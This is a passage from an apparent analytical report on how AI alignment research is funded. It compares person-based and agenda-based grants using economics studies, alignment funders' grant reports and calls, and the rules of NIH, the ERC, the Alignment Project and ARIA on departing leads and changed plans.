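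That would fit the HHMI results, since HHMI's investigators already had tenure or were close to it. The hypothetical interpretability researcher is in a weaker position, because her salary may depend on the grant. Her $300,000 over three years matches the median grant at the universities in the survey. A promise of a job when the grant ends might make her more willing to take risks than a fourth year of funding would.

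When the grant amount doubled, the share of professors who would expand current projects rose by nearly two percentage points, and the share who would try a new direction fell by about one. The second result is weak once Myers and Tham allow for the number of tests they ran. They suggest that a new direction may need people who are hard to find, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills, so a large sum is easier to spend on a project already under way.

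In another exercise, the professors compared a short grant with a longer one and said how much the longer one would have to pay to be equally attractive. They would give up roughly $50,000 for an extra year, on grants that averaged about $780,000. If alignment researchers also value extra time this little, few will complain when a funder shortens its grants to make them larger, even if the change discourages the slow work the funder hopes for.

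The survey has obvious weaknesses. Only about 3% of the invited professors completed it, though their funding and publications looked similar to those of the rest. Respondents didn't have to spend any money. Each had to pick exactly two changes, so the answers show shifts in priority but not how much anyone's work would change. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who has studied science funding, told Nature that he didn't know what to make of the small effects. They might come from the study's design, or one grant may be too small a part of a scientist's incentives to change her behaviour.

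The survey also can't show what happens when a funder gives freedom to someone who had none. Every imaginary grant could pay for any research the professor liked, so all of them were person-based in how the money could be spent. The experiment tests whether a researcher who is already free does something different with more time or money. Myers and Tham conclude that grant terms probably matter more for who applies than for what the winners do, which would make selection the more important decision.

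### Paying scientists to work on the funder's topic

A funder that has chosen an agenda can find people to work on it through a *request for proposals*, a public call for applications to do research on a specified topic. NIH runs many such competitions, often with $2 million to $3 million set aside for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. Kyle Myers used these competitions to estimate how much it costs to move a scientist from one topic to another.

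In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) measured how closely each call for proposals matched a scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied. Scientists who apply for a distant topic give up familiar work for a chance at the money, so their decisions indicate how large the expected reward has to be. Myers estimated that a 30% change in a scientist's research requires an expected reward of roughly $4 million, which is more than NIH pays under any of its common grants. He did not observe scientists' responses to a reward of that size, so the figure depends on his model of how they weigh an uncertain prize against familiar work.

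*Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, reports that scientists' past work affected whether they applied far more than the size of the budget did. Being in the top 1% for similarity to the call raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. A call for proposals therefore mostly attracts people whose work is already very close to its topic.

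Scientists who win grants follow the funder's topic for a while. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of success because NIH's budgets differed. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four or five years. That may be enough for an agenda-based funder that needs a particular tool or dataset, but a funder that hopes to create a permanent group of specialists should worry, because many will go back to their old subject when the money runs out.

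Targeted grants can still be worthwhile despite the high cost of getting scientists to change subject. In the published version of *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) found that more productive scientists tended to pursue these grants, and that this might more than cover the extra expense. A funder could also pay a scientist simply to change her laboratory's focus. Myers knew of no grant with that sole purpose, since funders almost always want papers in return. Such a grant would back the person for the first year, while she learned the new subject, and could back an agenda once she had a plan.

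### When a leading scientist dies

Economists can measure what a lead contributes to other people's work better by studying sudden deaths than ordinary departures, because a sudden death has nothing to do with the state of the research. Leads often leave because the work is failing, or because it has succeeded so well that a richer employer wants them, so simply comparing laboratories before and after a departure can mislead.

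In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly in mid-career. They defined eminence by measures such as large grants, many citations, or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They compared these scientists' co-authors with co-authors of similar scientists who were still alive, counting each co-author's papers and giving more weight to those in influential journals.

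After the death, the co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8% on average and didn't recover. The drop was larger for co-authors who worked on closely related subjects. Having worked in the same place made much less difference. The economists conclude that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas. If they had only lost help with equipment or introductions to useful people, those who worked nearby or were socially closest should have suffered most.

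A fall of 5% to 8% is modest for any one person, but a leading scientist may have dozens of co-authors, so the total loss can be large. The fall also suggests a limit on what an agenda-based grant can preserve. The co-authors became permanently less productive even though they kept their jobs and their own laboratories, had access to everything the dead scientist had published, and had worked with him directly. Most successors would be in a weaker position.

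The study follows people, but a line of research can prosper even while the people who started it struggle. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) therefore followed subfields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They started with 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. To define each small subfield a scientist had worked in, they used a program that finds papers with similar content. They compared these subfields with those of similar scientists who hadn't died.

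Collaborators published far fewer papers in the affected subfields, consistent with the earlier study. But scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. Many of the new authors hadn't been active in the subfield before. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

The likely explanation is that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader while he was alive. Entering the field was harder for them where his surviving collaborators formed a tight group or influenced journals and grants. A leader can deter outsiders without deliberately blocking anyone. A young scientist may avoid a subject because she expects its best-known figure to publish first, or his friends to review her paper.

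The two results are compatible, because the collaborators can produce less while their field gains. The fall of 5% to 8% is in each collaborator's total output, on any subject, while the rise of 8% is in outsiders' papers within a small subfield, so the percentages don't cancel out. Citations are also an imperfect sign of progress, since a new approach can attract attention without being right.

This weakens the assumption that it is always worth paying to keep an agenda going. In the worked example, a successor who produced half as much as the lead still added to the total. But the successor a grantee proposes will often be one of the lead's collaborators, the group that published fewer papers in the field after a leading scientist died. If funding that person also keeps an outsider from entering, the funder loses the work the outsider would have done. A person-based grant that ends when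 the lead goes leaves the money available for the outsider. The study didn't examine either kind of grant, so we can't tell from it how often the outsider would be the better choice.

### What carries over to alignment

HHMI investigators needed four or five years to pull ahead of the prize winners, even with generous budgets and laboratories already running. A funder that gives an alignment researcher complete freedom for three years and then judges her on results may therefore end its support just before the benefits appear. But the early change of plan at Safeguarded AI suggests that alignment funders may not have five years to wait. If they rely on citations to show whether a researcher chose well, they may find out too late to act on it.

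Citations would be a poor guide for alignment funders in any case. The economists could use them to count breakthroughs in biology because biologists, unlike alignment researchers, publish in journals and mostly agree on which results matter. Expert ratings like those used for the Pioneers might work better if a funder chose judges who disagree with each other and reported each judge's scores separately.

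The numbers are also far smaller in alignment. In 2012 Azoulay and colleagues counted about 27,000 active R01 grants, with 4,000 new projects each year, while the Alignment Project's first round made a little over 60 awards. A study of alignment that copied the HHMI design would have fewer people and even wider margins of error than the HHMI study, whose results already allow anything from 23% to 215%. Small numbers also make each departure more serious. When a leading biologist dies, scores of other laboratories may be studying related questions, whereas an alignment agenda might have one lead and a handful of colleagues.

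That makes it doubtful that outsiders would fill the gap. The scientists who entered after a death already had training, staff and grants in neighbouring subjects, and Myers's results suggest that people rarely move much further than that. Some alignment work is close to existing fields. Thousands of machine-learning researchers could learn to test probes on a language model without changing subject very far, but far fewer could take over a mathematical theory that its lead had developed almost alone. Continuity is therefore probably worth more for agendas like that theory, although successors are also hardest to find for them.

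Finally, most leads who leave an alignment agenda take another job. The loss of ideas may be smaller than after a death, because a living lead can still answer a colleague's questions, or larger, because she can take the best members of her team with her. She also keeps her reputation. If outsiders avoid a topic because they don't want to compete with her, her move from a nonprofit to a government institute won't change their minds, especially if she keeps working on the same problem with more money.

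## What alignment funders say they want and what they have funded

Alignment's closest equivalent to the HHMI study is what its funders say about their own choices in interviews, calls for proposals and published grant reports.

### What funders told MATS

MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 31 people in the field, including researchers, heads of organisations and funders, for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024). The funders of independent researchers said they saw plenty of talented applicants. They wanted fewer speculative new agendas and more proposals within a few existing directions, such as those in Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals or on MATS mentors' agendas.

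The report divides researchers into Connectors, who come up with new agendas, Iterators, who run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, and Amplifiers, who manage and communicate. It infers that these funders would rather back Iterators. Small organisations also wanted Iterators, because their founder is usually a Connector pursuing her own ideas and has little need for another. One interviewee said there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

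The report doesn't state how many of the 31 were funders or how many people held each view, so it's unclear how many funders expressed this preference. All the interviews were anonymous, and the report presents the results as a "distilled consensus." MATS also has a stake in the answer, because it supplies researchers to its mentors' agendas and Open Philanthropy is one of its donors.

A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Someone who might found a new agenda doesn't yet have an organisation that could report needing her. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

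Other critics feared that the preference would leave new agendas without funding. Work on a popular subject is easy to recognise as productive, so it attracts money, which attracts more researchers, who produce more of it. If 10,000 people worked on interpretability and ten on the mathematical theory of what an agent is, nearly all the vacancies and concrete proposals would come from interpretability, even if the other subject were more promising. A newcomer who wanted to spend three years thinking about alignment from scratch would see that nobody funded this and wouldn't apply, so funders would conclude that no such people existed.

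This is a good reason not to treat current demand as a guide to what the field needs. But it doesn't show that the neglected proposals are good, and the interviewees complained partly about quality. People at MATS also doubted that long stipends would help young researchers who had no mentor and no way to find out whether their ideas worked.

Because of the interviews, MATS decided to weight its intake towards Iterators. For a follow-up by MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They still mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experimental work. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions, and MATS hasn't formally checked how its 2024 findings held up. If the interviewees are right, a funder that chose a three-year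 grantee to suit 2024 demand may see demand change before the grant ends.

### Grants made because of the researcher

The Long-Term Future Fund left the most detailed public record of why alignment researchers got money, because its managers signed their own explanations. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants worth $1.65 million. The best-known is $35,000 for John Wentworth, an independent researcher who wanted to test whether AI systems naturally learn the same high-level concepts that people use. If they do, it might be easier to train a model to pursue the right goals.

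Four of the six fund managers gave Wentworth's application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the explanation, found the project exciting but said he would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't. He thought researchers who had done good work should get "a sort of tenure", so that they could pursue ideas other people didn't find exciting. But unlike a tenured professor, who keeps her salary when an idea fails, Wentworth had one modest award and would have to apply again.

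Hubinger extended the same reasoning to a collaborator. David Reber asked for $3,273 to build a demonstration of a theory by Michael Cohen. Hubinger had mixed feelings about the project but backed it, largely because he trusted Cohen, who was keen for Reber to do it.

Two years later another manager went further and backed a researcher whose direction he thought was wrong. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report for January 2022 to April 2023, lists $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's research. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the application, disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's alignment work, and would probably have turned him down if he had been choosing by agenda. Yet he ranked the fund's grants to Turner among its best of recent years, because Turner had found more than he expected in an approach he had thought would be fruitless.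 Habryka wanted to reward work that proved him partly wrong.

The fund's largest awards to individuals in these early rounds paid for doctorates. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) promised Richard Ngo up to $150,000 for a three-year PhD on the analogy between human intelligence and future AI. In 2021 it gave $250,000, seven times Wentworth's grant, to Amon Elders, who hadn't settled on a topic. Adam Gleave, the manager responsible, was usually wary of funding PhDs because universities and governments pay for most good students, so those who apply to a small fund have often been rejected elsewhere. Elders was an exception because, as a foreign student in Britain after Brexit, he was ineligible for most other funding. He received five offers, including ones from Oxford and Cambridge.

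Gleave's main worry about Elders was that he would work on something with no long-term importance and then stay with it. He wrote that research directions are "sticky", partly because teams hire people who have already done similar work. Another doctoral student received $41,869 for expenses such as office equipment and a cleaner. Gleave thought there was a 25% chance that this student wouldn't turn to safety-relevant work within three years, in which case Gleave would regret the grant. A person-based grant lets researchers change direction, but Myers's estimates of what it costs to move scientists to a new subject suggest that Gleave was right to worry that they may not want to.

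In the same report, Gleave said he would gladly pay $50 for an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time and leaned against paying $200. He added that a strong or weak track record could change those figures fourfold.

The fund sometimes let a lead it trusted choose the people. It gave David Krueger up to $200,000 for students and computing at his new Cambridge laboratory, without restricting how he spent it. Gleave recognised that Krueger might spend the money on a student the fund would have rejected. But Krueger had to make offers quickly to compete with other universities, and Gleave doubted that the fund would judge the students better than Krueger could.

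Funders have to judge an applicant with no record on other evidence. The fund knew almost nothing about Marc Carauleanu when he asked for $2,491 to study how altruism evolved in humans. Hubinger liked the project and took it as a sign of good research taste. He used the plan to judge the person, much as HHMI does when it asks applicants about their research.

### Grants that relied on referees

In November 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 for her learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to build a mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment. The grant description named both Kosoy and the agenda. Habryka said he didn't fully understand the agenda, so he relied mainly on referees, including researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. Almost all of the referees thought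 the agenda was worth pursuing and that Kosoy should have the money to pursue it.

The fund later approved another $100,000 to cover half of Kosoy's pay for two years, with MIRI paying the other half. Bergal and colleagues report that by then Habryka still hadn't found anyone else who could explain the work to him simply. He had received good references for Kosoy, and had seen her make comments elsewhere that showed a deep understanding of alignment.

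The fund could hardly have run this as an agenda-based grant, though it looks like one on paper. If Kosoy had left, the fund would have had to judge how well a successor understood mathematics that its own manager couldn't follow. It would have needed the same referees to choose the new lead and then to judge her progress.

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, ran a grant programme funded with $12 million from Open Philanthropy and considered only researchers nominated by experts. It explained on its *Grantmaking* page that it had too little capacity to evaluate everyone, and said it hoped to issue public calls soon. Each award on the page still has a defined subject. Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, for example, is trying to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than any human.

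FAR.AI considers only people who have been nominated, but it doesn't say how it chose among them or whether they can change their projects. Nomination may be a sensible way to save time, but it leaves out able people the nominators have never met. Kim criticized grantmakers who search their own contacts for the same reason.

### Calls that named the research

Alignment funders were publishing lists of topics long before they had much money. In *Funding for alignment research* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered about $120,000 in total, at $10,000 a month for up to a year, and listed 20 directions that interested him. These included how to train an AI to give its overseer the information needed to judge its actions, and whether anyone could show that certain approaches to alignment wouldn't work.

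Christiano listed topics to attract applicants but let the researchers decide how to proceed. He promised to pay "for whatever you get done", because he had found that detailed roadmaps are often unhelpful in open-ended research. His first awards were $20,000 to one researcher and $10,000 to each of two others.

Christiano also offered something close to the late reward in Manso's model. Suppose a researcher received $60,000 for six months and Christiano later valued her work at $300,000. She could sell him 30% of the credit for $90,000 and use the money to continue. If he valued the work at much less, she could decline to sell. The scheme uses Christiano's opinion in place of visible success, which alignment lacks, so it works only as well as he can judge the work. He has since stopped making grants.

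Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) announced a plan to spend roughly $40 million in five months, more than 300 times Christiano's budget. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas and starred eight favourites, such as experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training. It warned that proposals in three other areas would face a high bar, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence.

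Those warnings are consistent with what funders had told MATS a year earlier. New agendas could get funding, but only if they were better than a proposal on a starred topic. The hypothetical interpretability researcher would have had an easier time, because the list included using probes to detect a model's harmful actions.

Open Philanthropy said the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and didn't claim that it contained the most important research. Christiano had also warned applicants that he would probably fund areas he already understood. In both cases the choice of agenda depended partly on who was available to read the applications. A list helps a funder with few evaluators by drawing proposals towards areas those evaluators know. Referees instead let a funder support work its staff can't assess, as they did for Kosoy.

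The 2025 call also covered several kinds of grant, ranging in size from $50,000 to $5 million. Some paid for a single project lasting six months to two years. Others provided start-up money for a new professor's laboratory or general support for an existing nonprofit, both of which leave the recipient more room to change plans.

The Alignment Project asked for more detailed plans. AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. It assessed them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. Only the last of these concerns the people rather than the work, but AISI doesn't say how much weight each criterion carried.

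According to AISI's *How to apply*, each shortlisted applicant then spent four weeks improving the full application with a research sponsor. Applicants and sponsors therefore shared the design work that Kim would give to specialists. In early 2026, reviewers and a moderation board chose 60 projects for up to £1 million each. GovConExec (2026), an American news site for government contractors, reported winners in eight countries.

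Some of the winning teams would have attracted attention with almost any plan. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that proposes and checks hypotheses, with as little tendency to act on its own as possible. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both prominent economists, are applying the theory of incentives to controlling AI. Both teams illustrate the project's range, as AISI says, but AISI has published nothing that shows whether an unknown economist with the same plan would have done as well.

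### Whether the money has moved from people to agendas

In date order, these grants suggest that alignment funders began by backing promising individuals and turned to agendas as the sums grew. Christiano's list doesn't fit this pattern, because he published it when the whole budget was smaller than one later PhD grant. A larger problem is that the answer depends on whether one counts grants or money.

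In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), Wentworth reported that grantmakers who used to complain of too few good applicants now complained of too little money. He was passing on what he had heard in conversation. One reader added figures for AI safety grants in 2022:

| | Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |
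| Average grant | about $1.3 million | $38,000 |
| Total | over $70 million | about $5 million |

The fund that specialised in small grants, often to individuals, made most of the awards in the table, but the fund that favoured organisations gave more than nine-tenths of the money. The reader suggested a practical reason for this, that checking a $1 million grant to a well-known organisation may take no more effort than checking a $10,000 grant to a stranger. Another reader thought the real divide was between applicants the grantmakers knew and those they didn't, whether or not the applicants belonged to an organisation.

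Budget growth would push funders towards organisations even if they had no preference between backing individuals and backing agendas. A funder whose budget grows tenfold while its staff only doubles has to make larger grants, and few individuals can spend $1 million on research alone.

Small person-based grants continued as the larger sums arrived. The Long-Term Future Fund made 27 grants in its spring 2021 round and 327 between January 2022 and April 2023, though the later period was much longer and not all the grants were for AI. Bergal and colleagues report that the fund raised its standard in late 2022, when money became scarce, and that 28% of its earlier grants that year would not have met the new standard. Wentworth expected the shortage to reduce training grants for junior people the most. That would have reduced support for unproven individuals without anyone deciding to prefer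 agendas.

In the fund's report on May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues also announced a higher bar for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, because other funders now supported it and they hoped to encourage work on other agendas. The fund leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, reasoning that a consensus tends to miss the rare big success. By contrast, funders had told MATS at about the same time that they wanted a few established directions.

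In 2025 and 2026 the largest open calls named the research they wanted. But Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, four times the planned budget of the 2025 call, partly because it believed in the team. AISI had expected a second round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026, but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

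There is fairly good evidence that funders have moved towards organisations and defined projects, but much less that they have stopped choosing people. They may have started choosing the people who run teams.

Fellowships are the main route left for someone with neither a team nor a track record. The 2025 call directed individuals wanting to enter the field to a separate Open Philanthropy career development programme. Staff there have described most of its grants as one-off awards lasting less than a year, with PhDs the main exception. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $316,000 to MATS itself in June 2022.

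MATS depends heavily on choosing the right people. Its research phase lasts only ten weeks, so yams and colleagues think it more reliable to select applicants who are already 90% of the way there than to train even a fast learner from scratch. They say the most valuable work during the programme happens between each fellow and her mentor. Organisations told MATS in 2025 that they learned more about a candidate from working with her, or from the praise of a trusted colleague who had, than from her publications. A mentor can form such an opinion during a fellowship, but some organisations complained that three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

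A funder considering giving someone three years of freedom would most want to know that. Fellows also usually work on a mentor's agenda, so the programme selects a person but gives them little choice of subject. MATS itself says that Connectors need something more like a residency, and that judging them on early output hurts their development.

### What the grant records leave out

Funders explain their decisions publicly only for successful applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down nearly 63% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and the Alignment Project turned down over 90%. Without the rejected applications, nobody can check whether strong researchers with weak plans were funded more often than unknown researchers with strong plans.

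Even for successful applicants, the public record is incomplete. In that period, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. The fund described most of the other grants in only a line or two. It also showed grantees its explanations before publishing them, so a manager who doubted someone's character or honesty had good reason to omit those doubts. Each explanation gives one manager's view, though several may have voted on the grant.

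Outcomes are even harder to find, though Zhang and colleagues describe a few. Joshua Clymer used $1,500 of computing to produce a published benchmark, which showed that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks don't automatically do so on hard ones. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards a master's degree, although some managers doubted the research directions he proposed. He produced several papers and got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to. Both grants seem to have achieved what the fund hoped, but papers and PhD places are early signs of a career more than signs of progress on alignment.

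The most ambitious claim concerns Logan Smith. He received $40,000 to build language-model tools for alignment researchers, but the result the fund reports is work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. Linchuan Zhang's impression was that research on sparse autoencoders, by independent researchers and by the AI company Anthropic, was among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior safety researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed about the independent researchers and thought only Anthropic's evidence was good enough for others to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible and admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it.

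Others have been harsher about grants to individuals in general. In an online argument over whether funders should give young researchers money with no questions asked, one researcher who had benefited from such support replied that grantmakers had already tried this many times, and that it had produced no field-changing work so far. The researcher added that relatively little seemed to have come of the grants many MATS graduates received to continue their research. The researcher based this opinion on people they had met, gave no figures, and still wanted more grants of some kinds.

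Another participant answered that funders had never tried it properly, because the grants were too short and required too much visible output. They said a fair test would give people at least two years with occasional mentoring, and judge them by how their thinking developed. This is also an opinion, but the slow start of HHMI's investigators gives it some support.

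## What grant terms say about a departing lead or a changed plan

Funders explain in public grant reports why they chose a researcher, but the contract determines who keeps the money if she leaves and how far she can change her plan. Two large public funders, the National Institutes of Health and the European Research Council, have detailed rules for both cases. Their rules differ most on who can stop a lead from taking a grant to a new job.

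### Who controls the grant when the lead leaves

NIH awards a research grant to an institution, which employs the lead. If the lead withdraws, the institution can propose a replacement. NIH's *Prior Approval Requirements* asks for a scientific justification, the new lead's biographical sketch, details of their other funding, and any changes to the budget or scope. If NIH finds the arrangement unacceptable, it can suspend or end the grant. The institution can also end the project itself if it can't find a suitable replacement.

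The same rule covers leads who only partly leave. The institution needs NIH's approval if a named lead will be away for three months or more, or will cut her time on the project by at least a quarter, for instance from 40% of her working time to 30%. Smaller cuts count towards that quarter, so she can't withdraw gradually without NIH finding out. Alignment funders could use a similar rule, because a lead who takes a job elsewhere and stays on as an adviser hasn't formally left but may give her agenda far less attention than before.

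An NIH grant can also move with its lead if the old institution agrees to give it up. The new institution receives at most the direct costs that NIH had already recommended for the remaining time, plus the associated overheads. NIH normally allows the move only if the equipment and other lasting benefits of the grant can go too. NIH can skip a new peer review if the lead plans no significant change in objectives and the new institution has suitable facilities.

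The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research proposed by individual scientists, also signs its grant agreements with institutions. But the European Commission's model agreement (2026) requires the host institution to let the grant move if the lead asks and the project's objectives remain achievable. The host can object only if national law makes the transfer impossible. Institutions make the same promise in the commitment letter for the ERC's 2027 calls, before they know whether they will get the money.

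If the funder asks, the old host must pass on any advance payment that an approved report doesn't yet cover. Equipment bought and used only for the project can move as well, in return for the part of its cost that the old host hasn't yet written off. The ERC's template contract between researcher and host (2022) requires the lead to tell the host immediately about a planned transfer, propose how much of the project to move, and give a detailed statement of her results so far. A colleague who stays behind could start from that statement, but would need other funding for whatever part of the project has moved.

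The invented researcher has $175,000 of her grant unspent when she leaves her nonprofit for a government institute. If NIH's rules applied, the nonprofit could, with NIH's approval, either nominate a successor or release the grant to the institute. If the ERC's rules applied, the researcher would decide whether to ask for a transfer, and the nonprofit would have almost no grounds for refusing.

NIH's approach lets an institution keep a grant after the person who thought of the project leaves for a better offer, which gives the rest of the team a chance to keep their salaries. The ERC's approach lets the researcher take the money with her, which strengthens her position with her employer at the expense of the colleagues she leaves behind. Moving the money probably does more for the research if she was the team's main source of ideas, as the studies of scientists' deaths suggest leaders often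 are. NIH's approach looks better if the project mostly needs people to finish building a tool.

### What a lead can change without asking

Being able to move a grant doesn't make the lead free to change its subject. The ERC requires the host to guarantee her scientific independence, including her choice of team members and her use of the budget, but she must spend that budget on the project's scientific objectives. An ERC grant is therefore closer to a person-based grant when the lead changes jobs than when she wants to change her research subject.

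The lead on an NIH grant can generally change her methods without permission, but her institution needs NIH's approval to change the project's direction, aims or purpose. The institution is the first to judge whether a change is big enough to report. NIH lists possible signs of such a change, including shifting from one disease to another, replacing one animal model with another, or applying a new technology. Financial signs include buying a piece of equipment for more than $25,000, or changing spending in one budget category by a quarter or more of the total award.

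Under these rules, the invented researcher could probably replace one type of probe with another. If she stopped studying hidden goals and moved to another topic, her employer would have to ask the funder for permission. The case is harder if she still wanted to find hidden goals but no longer thought any probes would work. Her purpose would be the same, but she would need permission to drop probes if the approved aims named them.

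Alignment funders would have trouble copying the list literally. Moving an experiment to a newer language model might count as a change of animal model, and researchers may want to do that several times during a three-year grant. Moving $25,000 from salaries to computing in a budget of $100,000 a year would also reach the financial threshold. A funder could avoid many approval requests by requiring approval only when the research question changes and letting the lead choose the models and tools.

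Capecchi ignored his NIH reviewers' advice and still won renewal. An alignment researcher who took the same risk might have no visible success to show, so she has more reason to get permission first.

Finding a successor or rethinking a plan takes time, so the rules on unspent money matter too. NIH specifies in each award notice whether the institution can automatically carry money into the next year. If it can't, then to carry money over it must send NIH a detailed budget, a scientific reason for spending the money and an explanation of why some is left. The institution can also extend the final period once, by up to 12 months, without approval. A project that loses its lead near the end might use that year to train a replacement. The government closes the accounts after five years and returns the balance to the Treasury.

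### Terms at the Alignment Project, ARIA and Coefficient Giving

The Alignment Project treats a departure more severely than either NIH or the ERC. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, and the funding agreement ends if she moves to another university. The document's answer on this point doesn't mention a transfer to the new university or a replacement lead at the old one, so as worded, the agreement would end even if everyone involved wanted the work to continue.

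Short grants make this easier to defend. AISI recommends four to six months for projects it funds directly and six to 24 months for the programme as a whole. If the lead of a six-month project left halfway through, a successor might spend most of the remaining time learning the work. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes training costs, because AISI expects teams to have the necessary skills already. It also excludes contingency costs, so a host can't set aside grant money for a change of lead. These arguments are weaker for a two-year project worth £1 million, where a successor could have a year or more to work.

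The standard agreement used by DSIT, the British government department that funds AISI, makes the host the sole recipient of the grant. Other coalition members may set different terms. DSIT reviews each grant monthly and normally pays after the host has done the work and paid for it, so a departing lead should leave little unspent money behind. If DSIT has paid in advance, anything the host hasn't spent or committed when the grant ends counts as "Unspent Monies" under the agreement. If DSIT asks for repayment, the host is responsible for recovering money it has passed to collaborators.

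The agreement describes the funded activities, and DSIT pays only for spending on them. A researcher who simply switched to a different question would risk doing unfunded work. If she can't complete the project, the host must tell the Alignment Project, which then holds a formal review. The funders can stop paying or ask for a partial refund unless there are valid reasons. AISI doesn't define a valid reason in that answer, so it is unclear whether "the method doesn't work" would count.

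AISI accepts papers and experiments as final outputs, so a project that tests probes thoroughly and reports that they fail could still count as complete. That gives a lead who loses faith in the method in month three a reason to run the remaining tests. In a six-month project, this wastes little time, and the negative result may be useful to others. In a two-year project, she could do a lot of work on a method she no longer believes in.

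DSIT can also end a grant when nobody is at fault, and its funding letter cuts the notice for this from three months to 30 working days (about six weeks). AISI tells applicants that they can't negotiate the terms. Monthly reviews and six weeks' notice provide much less advance commitment than Manso's model requires, even if DSIT rarely uses its right to withdraw.

ARIA can initiate changes to a project. Its standard agreement with organisations (ARIA, 2024) makes the planned activities and agreed outputs part of the contract, but ARIA also expects its programme directors to set technical goals for the teams, redirect their work and cut projects that aren't working. A director could quickly approve a researcher's request to abandon probes, or could tell her to abandon them while she still thought they were promising. ARIA has kept some contracts in place through larger changes. When Ammann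 took over Safeguarded AI, ARIA left the contracts, funding and objectives of the teams building its tools unchanged. When it cancelled a planned second phase of applications work, it let the first-phase projects finish.

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call offered both project grants and general support, a looser type of grant under which a nonprofit can usually replace a research lead without rewriting the grant's purpose. With either type, Coefficient Giving and the grantee have to settle in each grant agreement whether the funder must approve a new lead and whether it can take back unspent money.

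The table compares the written rules of NIH, the ERC and the two British funders. The last row describes ARIA's contract for a grant held by an individual.

| Grant | Who holds it | If the lead changes employer | If the plan changes | Unspent money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Institution | Institution proposes a successor or gives up the grant; NIH must approve | Approval needed for new aims, but usually not for new methods | Institution can carry it over, sometimes only with approval |
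| ERC | Host institution | Lead can ask to move it; host can object only under national law | Objectives must remain achievable if the grant moves | Advance payments can move to the new host |
| Alignment Project | Host organisation | Agreement ends | Formal review if the host can't complete the project | Usually little, because payment follows the work |
| ARIA, individual | Researcher | No employer holds the grant | Planned activities are part of the contract | Researcher repays it |

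### When no institution holds the grant

A funder may want to pay a researcher directly so that her employer can't control the money. OpenAI, for example, ran a $150,000 fellowship for graduate students working on alignment, half for living costs and half for computing and research. It hoped to pay the computing money directly to the students, so that they could decide how to use it without going through their universities. The Alignment Project, by contrast, accepts a PhD student as lead applicant only if the university employs her.

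But a researcher who is paid directly may still have agreed to do a particular piece of work, so the grant isn't always person-based. The October 2024 version of ARIA's (2024) contract for individuals includes the planned activities, the agreed outputs and the original application, much like the contract for organisations.

She also takes on duties that an employer would normally handle. The March 2024 version of ARIA's terms requires an individual to repay unspent money (ARIA, 2024). Suppose the invented researcher held her own grant on these terms and received $100,000 at the start of each year. After fifteen months she would have spent $125,000 of the $200,000 paid so far, and would owe $75,000 if the grant ended then. If ARIA wanted back money she had already passed to a collaborator, she would have to recover it herself. A university could cover a shortfall from its own funds while it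 sorted out the accounts, but an individual may have only her savings.

Nobody else has a duty to continue an independent researcher's work. When an employee leaves, her institution can advertise the job, ask a colleague to take over and keep her files on its systems. An independent researcher's code and notes may be in her personal accounts, where failed experiments and half-finished ideas are especially easy to lose. If she dies or falls seriously ill, the funder may not find out until she misses a report. NIH doesn't allow transfers of grants held by individuals, so another researcher would need a new NIH award.

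Many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees have worked without an institution. The fund's short public descriptions state the purpose of a grant but not what a grantee owes if she takes a job or changes her plan, so EA Funds and its grantees have to settle that in their agreements.

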